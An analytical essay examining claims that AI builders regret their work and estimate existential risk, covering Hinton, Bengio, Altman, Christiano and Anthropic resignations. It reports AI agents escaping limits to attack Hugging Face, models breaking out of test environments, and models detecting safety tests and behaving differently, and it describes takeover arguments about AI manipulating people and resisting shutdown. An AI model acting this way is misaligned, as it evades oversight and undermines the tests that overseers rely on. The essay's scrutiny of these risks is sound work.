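# Chatbot creators' regret and researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI

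## Who built the chatbots, and what "remorse" and "existential risk" mean here

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, came out in November 2022. Since then, some of the scientists and engineers whose work led to it have warned that later AI systems could escape human control and even cause human extinction, while others in the field think this very unlikely. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and Pennington, a computer scientist, wrote in Psychiatric Times' *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (2025) that many experts who helped develop chatbots now have "creators' remorse" and see an "appreciable risk" that today's servant will turn into an "existential monster".

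Frances and Pennington named none of these experts and cited no survey. Their sentence makes two claims. Checking the first requires finding out which builders said what, and whether it amounts to remorse. Checking the second requires finding out how probable researchers think such a catastrophe is. The claims need separate checks because a few eminent people could feel remorse while most of their colleagues see little danger, or a whole field could see serious danger without anyone in it feeling regret.

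Frances had written of an "appreciable risk" ten weeks earlier, in *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). There he said that the risk was admitted by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, who co-founded the company. His only reference was a Fortune article about Altman's fears. Altman and Musk were both running companies that build chatbots at the time, which is hard to reconcile with remorse.

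### From rules to neural networks

The first chatbot worked almost nothing like ChatGPT. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template, and reassembled the pieces into a reply. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) gives the example "It seems that you hate me". A template that looks for "you" followed later by "me" isolates the word "hate", and a matching rule inserts it into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works for any word in that slot, whatever the word means. If the program found no keyword, it usually printed a remark with no content. Weizenbaum had it play a psychotherapist because a therapist can answer a story about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats.

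Modern chatbots run on neural networks instead of such a list of rules. A neural network is a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The network produces an output, and the training procedure measures how far it was from the right one, then shifts each connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The errors shrink over many examples.

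Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, championed this way of working from the early 1980s, according to GeekWire. For a long time it seemed unlikely to succeed. Between 2006 and 2011, students in Hinton's laboratory and in those of Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun used one of his earlier inventions, the Boltzmann machine, to give networks with many layers a useful starting point. By 2009 two of Hinton's students had slightly beaten the best existing methods for recognising fragments of speech. Hinton gave this account in his Nobel lecture, reported in CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), and credited Boltzmann machines with ending the belief that deep networks "would never work". Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for making deep neural networks "a critical component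 of computing", according to the citation printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*.

In 2012, two of Hinton's graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, worked with him to build AlexNet, a neural network that recognised the contents of photographs. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, dates today's prevailing approach to AI from AlexNet. Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards. Very few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before AlexNet and almost all did afterwards, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize to be preserved*. Hinton says that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize".

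Language required another change in neural network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, so extra chips sat idle until the previous word was done. A transformer relates all the words in a training passage to one another at once. Engineers can therefore spread the work over thousands of chips and train much larger networks on much more text.

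OpenAI and its competitors used this for pretraining. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training then adjusts its connections to make the actual next word more probable. To predict well across hundreds of billions of words, a network has to learn grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. The result is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering a question. OpenAI therefore added training on human feedback. People compared pairs of answers, a second network learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and further training pushed the first network towards answers that the second rated highly. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, led some of the early work on this method.

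OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". Frances and Pennington put its audience at one million users after five days and 100 million after two months. ChatGPT took its format from ELIZA. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, points out that OpenAI chose a chatbot as the interface for GPT-3, a language model it already had, and suspects that the ability to create personas was the deciding factor.

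Given this history, "creator" can mean several things. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun supplied a general method decades before there was a product, and the same method is used in speech recognition and photo search. None of them built ChatGPT. Staff at the AI companies later worked on the chatbots themselves, though the safety researchers among them were responsible for making the systems controllable, not more capable. Sutskever belongs in both groups because he went on to co-found OpenAI. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* called Christiano one of ChatGPT's creators, although he had left OpenAI almost two years before the launch. The description has some basis, because ChatGPT depends on the feedback method, but Christiano did not build ChatGPT and then recoil from it.

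### Regret, fear, resignation and probability

"Remorse" also blurs several things that a builder might express, and the people who express them are often different people.

Regret is the wish to have acted otherwise. Remorse, in its strict sense, adds guilt. Hinton, the most famous of the alarmed founders, said in December 2024 that he had no "guilty regret" and would do the same again, though he wished he had thought about safety earlier.

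People can fear where the technology leads without regretting their part in it. In September 2026 Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses even the most capable humans, without better alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported his words in the week he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Someone who feared the technology might well take that seat, but it would be a strange choice for someone who wished he had never been involved with the company.

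Resigning in protest is better evidence of sincerity than giving an interview, because it means giving up a job. But people who resign in protest are usually objecting to their employer's conduct. Jacob Coxon, who left the AI company Anthropic that same month and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, of "gambling with our lives". Someone can believe that and still be proud of their own work. Some people also leave for reasons other than protest. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

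Stating a probability is also different from expressing remorse. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon while working at the company and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Whether he feels remorse has no bearing on whether that estimate is right.

Weizenbaum, the earliest chatbot author to turn critic, does not fit any of the current patterns very well. He had wanted ELIZA to demonstrate a technique, and the way people took to it disturbed him. His secretary, trying it out, asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. He wrote in 1976 that he had not realised brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He found it worse that others were delighted. The Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby saw a future for automated therapy, and the astronomer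 Carl Sagan imagined networks of therapy terminals like telephone booths. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* recounts that Weizenbaum called the idea "obscene".

His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, including therapy and anything else that calls for wisdom. He also worried about war, because officers in Vietnam had let computers they did not understand choose which hamlets to bomb. Surveillance worried him too, because machines that recognise speech make it easy to listen in on everyone. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, found the book "moralistic and incoherent" and replied that using programs as therapists would be moral if it cured people.

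Weizenbaum did not worry about extinction. He came closest on a panel in 2008, the year he died, when he said that nobody could understand the software running the world any longer and called this a "great danger for mankind". He meant that people had lost track of how their own programs came about, not that a machine might have aims of its own. ELIZA troubled him because such a weak program could fool people, whereas today's warnings concern systems that may become too capable to control. He is a precedent for a chatbot's author turning against the uses of his invention, but his views do not support the claim about existential risk.

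### What counts as existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If AI systems permanently took over the world but left people alive, that would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A war that killed a billion people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation later recovered.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, asks about extinction alongside "severe disempowerment", in which humanity permanently loses control of its future without necessarily dying out. A researcher who answers 5% to a question that combines the two may therefore think the chance of extinction is lower than 5%.

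In conversation people use a looser term, "p(doom)", for their estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe of this kind. The term, written like a probability in mathematics, began as shorthand among AI researchers and the online rationalist community and spread in 2023. "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Axios calls it a catch-all and lists routes ranging from people using AI to design biological weapons to an autonomous system that deceives its overseers and resists being switched off. The time span varies too. Hubinger's figure covers extinction within ten years. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", he specifies neither extinction nor a date. The two figures therefore don't show that one man is more than twice as worried as the other.

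One person can give several estimates without contradicting himself, because they can refer to different outcomes. In the interview behind the TechRadar story, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after AI systems reach human level at nearer 50/50. The headline used the 50%. In 2023, Christiano gave a fuller breakdown, with a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow ruins its future irreversibly within those ten years. These events overlap, so the figures cannot be added together. He could truthfully give his p(doom) as 20% or 46%, because the higher figure also includes permanent dystopias and other disasters that he would not attribute to an AI takeover.

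A percentage may also depend on an unstated condition. Some people estimate the risk given what governments and companies are likely to do about it, while others estimate the risk if nobody does anything, which is higher.

### Median and mean

Even when everyone answers the same question, there are two common ways to boil the answers down to one figure. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55%. The median is the middle answer once they stand in order: 5%. The mean is the arithmetic average:

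(0 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 55) / 5 = 81 / 5 = 16.2%

The mean is more than three times the median, mostly because of the most worried of the five researchers. If that researcher had answered 5% instead of 55%, the mean would be 6.2%, and with an answer of 95% it would be 24.2%. The median would be 5% in both cases. When people estimate small risks, high answers nearly always pull the mean above the median like this, because no one can answer below zero but there is a lot of room above.

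Both figures are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. The median describes the respondent in the middle, so it suits a claim about what a typical researcher thinks. If you have no idea which of the five to trust and give each an equal chance of being right, the mean, 16.2%, is the probability you should use, and the lone pessimist's answer should count for a lot. The problem comes when a writer reports what "the average researcher" thinks without saying which figure is meant. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the answers on extinction or severe disempowerment within a hundred years had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

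## The founders' case for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known AI builder to have become a critic, and his reputation for regret rests mostly on one newspaper interview. On May 1, 2023, the New York Times reported that he had left Google and, in the reporter's words, that a part of him now regretted his life's work. In the direct quotation, Hinton said only that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Other journalists soon dropped the "part of him". Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, wrote that he regretted the work and gave people's misuse of AI, rather than extinction, as the reason.

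Ten minutes after the Times story came out, Hinton met another journalist and told him, "I don't really have regrets." Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton repeated the excuse and added that, until very recently, the benefits of AI had looked great and certain, while the risks looked distant and uncertain. Hinton said the decision to work on it "may have turned out to be unfortunate" but was wise at the time.

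Hinton did not leave Google in protest. He wrote on Twitter that the company "has acted very responsibly", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He told Lazarus that at 75 he was finding technical work harder, that his praise for Google would be more credible once he had left, and that anyone who works for an organisation censors himself. He thought Google had held back its chatbots for years, until OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft forced it to release them.

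### Guilt and hindsight

Hinton explained his feelings more clearly after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. AFP (2024) quoted him as worrying that the overall result might be systems more intelligent than people that "eventually take control". Two months later he denied any "guilty regret", by which he meant the feeling of having done something one knew at the time to be wrong, CKPG Today reported. But he thought the outcome might be unfortunate, because superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected. A year after that, he explained that he had expected AI to be mainly good, in health care and education for example, and "wasn't very aware of the risks" (Sun, 2025).

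The idea of such a risk was not new. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in Stockholm in December 2024, Hinton pointed out that Alan Turing had already implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. Hinton had assumed that superintelligence was a long way off and that the problem could wait. He also told the New York Times how he used to answer people who asked why he worked on something potentially dangerous. He would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb: when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Hinton no longer says that. By his own account, his regret is that he started to worry so late.

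His tone has darkened since. *Geoffrey Hinton* (Stellar Moments, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC in January 2026 that he was "very sad" about what AI had become. In November he told the Guardian that people might turn out to have been better off never developing it. *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* (Booth, 2026) also reports his warning of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. Hinton is plainly afraid and regrets how things may turn out, but he has never said that he feels guilty.

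### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio rejected a headline about his regret and then published more self-criticism than Hinton has. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work* (May 31, 2023), he said he would have put safety before usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. Fortune (2023) repeated the quote behind the headline: "You could say I feel lost." That August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio objected that he had never claimed to feel lost over his life's work. He had said the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for society. Both accounts can be true, because the quote doesn't specify what he felt lost about.

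The essay describes how Bengio knew the argument for existential risk for years without acting on it. He read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book, and understood why a superhuman system with the wrong aims would be dangerous. But human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He still felt good about his work, "somehow looking the other way".

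When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language than reassured by its mistakes. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, and he suspected that this came from more computing power and better data, not a new principle. He cut his estimate for reaching human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years from 2023, with 90% confidence.

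Bengio called himself "wrong and short-sighted" for ignoring the harmful uses of his research, and counted himself among those who had been racing to build systems that nobody knew how to control. Researchers reach for comforting arguments, he wrote, because it hurts to think that they may have contributed to something destructive. He felt fear as well as regret, including fear for his grandson, then 20 months old. The pain of admitting harm can explain why he took so long to change his mind, but it can't show that his new view is correct. He admitted that his biases probably still affected it.

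In 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation that promotes safe AI development. That December, at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, he said catastrophic harms were "three to 10 or 20 years" away but attached no probability to that range, according to Landymore in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*. Since 2023, writers have also quoted a figure of about 20% for him, usually without defining the event or the period, so it is hard to compare with other people's estimates. He gave no number for catastrophe in his 2023 essay. In October 2026 he and Hinton were among about 400 scientists who asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

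Landymore describes both men as "wracked with contrition". That is defensible for Bengio and too strong for Hinton.

### Altman's lost sleep

Sam Altman's best-known remark is much weaker evidence of remorse. In June 2023, at an Economic Times event in New Delhi, he said he lost the most sleep over "the hypothetical idea that we already have done something really bad" by releasing ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2023), he added that there might be something hard and complicated in the system that his team had not understood and had already set in motion. Business Insider's headline, *Sam Altman says he worries making ChatGPT was 'something really bad'*, leaves out the word "hypothetical". Altman feared that he might one day have a reason for regret but did not claim to have one yet.

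In September 2025 Sam Altman told Tucker Carlson that he hadn't had a good night's sleep since ChatGPT launched, and laughed. Fortune (2025) reported that this time he was talking about small decisions, such as what the model refuses to answer and how it frames a reply, whose effects multiply across hundreds of millions of users. The remark is therefore not evidence that fear of extinction has kept him awake since 2022.

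In 2023, Altman described the worst case for AI as "lights-out for all of us". He gave no probability or date, and said that accidental misuse worried him more in the short term. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he is more uneasy about the pace, saying that models are becoming superhuman in many respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". These remarks express fear and uncertainty, but not regret.

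### Why digital systems might overtake people

Hinton and Bengio give reasons for alarm that do not depend on how they feel. They argue that digital systems can become more intelligent than people, and that capable agents will seek control as a means to other ends. They also argue that people have hardly any experience of controlling something smarter than themselves, and that nobody has a proven method for doing so.

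Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he believed brains worked better than the programs imitating them. He changed his mind partly because a Google language model, PaLM, could explain why a joke was funny, and partly because digital systems can share what they learn. Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a neural network on different computers and train each copy on different material. Each copy learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and the copies can pool those changes. A physicist can't transfer her connections to another person's brain, so she has to teach by talking, and Bengio estimates that speech can carry 39 bits per second.

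Hinton gives the example of a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so recognises conditions that most doctors never meet. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton also said large models hold perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain has. Bengio concluded that a machine built only on the principles of human intelligence would still be superhuman, because its hardware calculates exactly and communicates much faster.

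However, neural networks learn slowly. Training one takes vast amounts of data and electricity, whereas a brain runs on about 30 watts. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton replied that a model such as GPT-4 learns new things very quickly once trained, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new result faster than a school pupil. This only partly answers the objection, because the quick learning is separate from the learning that copies share. When a chatbot picks something up during a conversation, its connections don't change, so the other copies learn nothing unless someone gives them the same text. Still, copying a text takes far less time than teaching a person, and the slow training has to happen only once for all the copies.

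Linguists of Noam Chomsky's school object that these systems do not understand language at all. In an October 2024 telephone interview on the Nobel Prize website, titled *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton replied that neural networks process language much better than anything that school has produced. This proves competence without settling whether the systems understand language, but the argument about risk requires only competence.

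### Why a machine would seek control

Hinton grants that AI lacks built-in drives such as hunger or the wish to stay alive, but he thinks it could still be dangerous. He assumes only that people will give an agent tasks and let it choose the intermediate steps, or subgoals, which developers have good reason to allow because it makes the agent more efficient. Control over one's surroundings helps with almost any task, so Hinton expects a capable agent to adopt control as a subgoal, whatever its original aim. He compares the agent to a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping his spoon so that his mother will pick it up. The baby is trying to get control of his mother because that will help him get other things.

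Such a system would not need a body. Hinton said it could learn manipulation from Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and then get people to act for it. Bengio added that in 2023 people could already, at very little cost, turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that an agent will pursue control because control would be useful. Accountants could often save a client money by breaking into the tax office's computers, but hardly any do. Whether an AI agent behaves similarly depends on which actions its training has led it to consider and which to rule out. When Lazarus asked why the machines would want more power, Hinton answered with an argument from evolution. If several human-level systems exist, he argued, the one that makes the most copies of itself will displace the rest, as a more infectious variant of a virus does, and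 being nice to humans may not help it spread. That reply assumes that machines will copy themselves without permission. As long as companies decide which models run, the models that spread will be the ones customers want.

By October 2026 Hinton could point to actual events. He told the Guardian that people used to say AI agents going rogue and communicating with one another was science fiction, but "it's all happened". Constantin reports that the Guardian mentioned an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. The attack is good evidence that agents can get past restrictions, but weaker evidence that they seek power, because an agent can also break rules while trying to finish a narrow task.

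### Whether people could stay in charge

Hinton likes to ask for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He knows of one good case, a baby controlling its mother. He considers it a special case because evolution made the mother unable to bear the baby's crying and made her care about its welfare, and because the two are close in intelligence. He told Lazarus that Covid does not count because the virus harms people without controlling them.

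In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton addressed the objection that people build AI and can build it to obey, whereas no animal designed the species that came to dominate it. He said that programmers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but the network gets its structure from the data, so nobody programmed the finished system or knows exactly how it will work. Developers can reward it, punish it and show it good behaviour, much as parents do with a child. He therefore objects to training chatbots on all available text, including the diaries of serial killers.

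This is a good reply to anyone who expects complete control. But he also concedes that developers have some influence over what a system will want, and the mother in his example shows that a more intelligent being can serve a less intelligent one if it has the right motives. The difficulty is producing those motives reliably.

People also suggest switching a dangerous machine off. When Lazarus raised the idea, Hinton smiled and paraphrased HAL, the disobedient computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told the New Statesman that switching one off would be impossible. His remarks elsewhere explain why. A system much better than people at manipulation could talk them out of it, and destroying one computer would achieve little if a stored copy of the system could run on another. Both reasons apply only to a system that is already very capable. Until then, people could still switch it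 off, but only if they noticed the danger in time.

### No proven method

After reading more about AI safety in 2023, Bengio concluded that researchers did not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable. Hinton said that year that he couldn't see a path that "guarantees safety". Confino (2024) recalled the remark in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, when Hinton won the Nobel Prize. Hinton says everyone knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon and that the obstacle is political will, but he has no comparable remedy for AI.

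A guarantee of safety is a lot to ask, though, since engineers had none for early aircraft and made them safer by studying crashes. Yann LeCun has called an AI takeover "preventable rather easily". Even the alarmed founders do not think the danger has arrived. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

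The founders reply that nobody can learn from an accident that ends human control. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said. Bengio recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who both went on to work on the atomic bomb. Fermi put the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that scientists should avoid claims they can't support, but that people who have to make decisions can't wait for certainty.

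That is a strong case for taking precautions, but it gives no reason to expect alignment research to fail. Engineers might also learn from the smaller disasters Hinton predicts, such as blackouts, before a final one occurs.

He worries that too few people are trying. He complains that the companies care more about short-term profits (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). He still sees many ways to prevent the worst, but thinks the world is putting in nowhere near enough effort (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He also believes that AI is close to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their own successors. At the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, he and Paul Christiano both warned that the time left to solve alignment is shrinking fast (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*).

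### How likely Hinton thinks it is

The argument gives reasons to think a takeover is possible, but no way to calculate its probability. Hinton has said that anyone who is sure either that all will be fine or that AI will take over is crazy, but he has given figures when interviewers asked.

In May 2023 Lazarus pressed Hinton on the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton didn't want to give a number, then settled on 50%, on the principle that someone who understands very little about two alternatives should give them equal odds. He gave no time span. The figure carries very little information because it depends on how one divides the possibilities. With three outcomes (people stay in control, AI takes over and spares them, AI kills them), the same principle gives each a one-third chance.

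Hinton's usual estimate since then has been 10–20%, but reports differ on what it covers. TechSpot reports that in a 2025 CBS interview he meant the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans, with no date. Constantin gives the same range for AI wiping out humanity "in the coming decades". The two outcomes would be equally likely only if nearly every takeover ended in extinction. Speaking to the BBC in September 2026, he called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate" of the risk of human extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). This echoed Evan Hubinger's figure for the next ten years, but Semafor gives no period for Hinton's. Two months later he told Kennedy that there was "a significant chance" of extermination, without giving a number or a date. None of these reports attaches a condition to his estimates,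 such as what governments do in the meantime.

The range has also stayed put while his expectations about the technology changed. In December 2024 he gave a 50% chance of AI smarter than people arriving in the next 4 to 19 years. If his 10–20% covered the same period, and if only such an AI could take over, the risk once it arrived would be 20–40%:

10% / 50% = 20%, and 20% / 50% = 40%

By October 2026 he was saying that people had only a couple of years to adapt. Earlier arrival should raise the total risk over a fixed period unless he had also become more hopeful about control, and he shows no sign of that in his recent interviews. The simplest explanation is the one he gave CNN, that anyone who offers such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" from gut feeling.

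Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the 10–20% estimate was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you heard a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you wouldn't get on it. The analogy doesn't answer Huang's objection about where the number comes from, because the risk of a bus crash can be estimated from past crashes, while there have been no AI takeovers to count. But Hinton's practical point would hold even if the number were much lower, because most people would also refuse to board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing.

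## Warnings and resignations inside the AI companies

Hinton and Bengio mostly warned about systems that other people were building. Since 2024, some of the people who train and test those systems have given similar warnings, often on the day they resigned.

The first well-known departures were from OpenAI and concerned the company's conduct. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked there on forecasting and policy, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly once it came close to building AI as capable as people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team responsible for aligning superintelligence, left the following month. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Leike then joined Anthropic, so he evidently did not think everyone should stop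 training frontier models. Lichtenberg also counts Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI within days of Leike, among the exits over safety, but Sutskever said in his farewell message that he was confident the company would build AI safely.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, where he worked on chatbots' tendency to flatter users and on defences against bioterrorism, until he resigned in February 2026. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that employees face recurring pressure to set aside their values. He also wrote that the world is in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. PC Gamer mocked the letter as "vagueposting". Sharma did not single out AI, so his resignation is poor evidence about whether AI could cause extinction.

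In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the company's AI model, Claude, was producing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement and urged an industrywide pause, Fortune (2026) reported. Then OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for ways to slow development.

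### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years in pretraining, first at OpenAI, where he contributed to GPT-4o, and then for four months at Anthropic. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had worked on safety, Coxon had worked on making models capable, so he more closely resembles the remorseful chatbot creator whom Frances and Pennington describe. In his best-known lines, however, he blames his employers, not himself.

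Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic staff do understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible.

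The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports Coxon's argument that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work, but he considered it inadequate under that pressure. He concluded that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop this kind of AI.

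The day after resigning, Coxon said in an interview in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He did not report that Anthropic had broken a safety rule, so his charge of irresponsibility seems to be that racing is itself irresponsible.

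Coxon also had a technical reason for leaving when he did. Companies judge whether a model is safe largely by testing it, and he said that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. The tests are therefore becoming less informative while, by his account, the pressure to skip steps is growing.

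Like Hubinger, Coxon was talking about the near future, not today's chatbots. He told CNN that the idea of AI making itself more intelligent scared him. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, he told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, and that people inside the labs now talk of "crunch time" and "endgame".

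In his most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. His post doesn't say how many people hold this belief or how likely they think the outcome is, and "could" fits almost any probability above zero. Outsiders can't check what was said in private, but his colleagues could, and several of them answered him in public.

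Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million in two days. Lichtenberg suggests that public anger over data centres had made the audience receptive. He also says this may be an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

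### What his colleagues answered

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied within 90 minutes of Coxon's post about his colleagues' beliefs. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put his personal estimate of the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

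The last admission matters more than the percentage, because Hubinger can only guess at the chance of extinction, as everyone else does, but is very well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan. He later clarified that he considers today's models low risk and worries about future AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Anthropic therefore lacks a plan for systems that don't exist yet, so there is still some time to find one.

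Hubinger's figure also covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. It covers the decade from September 2026 to 2036, so Hubinger could still believe that most of the danger comes after 2030. He supports Coxon's account of what people at the labs believe, but not necessarily Coxon's date.

Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Marks also said, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this was his impression and not the result of a poll.

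Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the sentiment was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his own probability for literal extinction, but he thought humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between all the ways AI could go badly.

Together, the posts confirm that people at several labs hold the view Coxon described. They can't show how common it is, because anyone who thought he was exaggerating had less reason to post and more to lose by appearing complacent.

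### Christiano's argument and his two estimates

The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board, though he held much the same view of the danger as Coxon. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and he gave reasons for thinking that the danger might be close.

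Christiano began with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might have systems that could fully automate its research within 18 months, and Christiano thought this could take anywhere from several months to several years. Once AI systems do the research, each improvement yields more and better AI researchers, so the next improvement can come sooner. This loop could stop because good ideas become harder to find or because there is too little computing power for experiments. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain but thought the loop might be strong enough to overcome both obstacles. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than all the time since the transformer appeared in 2017, and he believed the result would be superintelligence.

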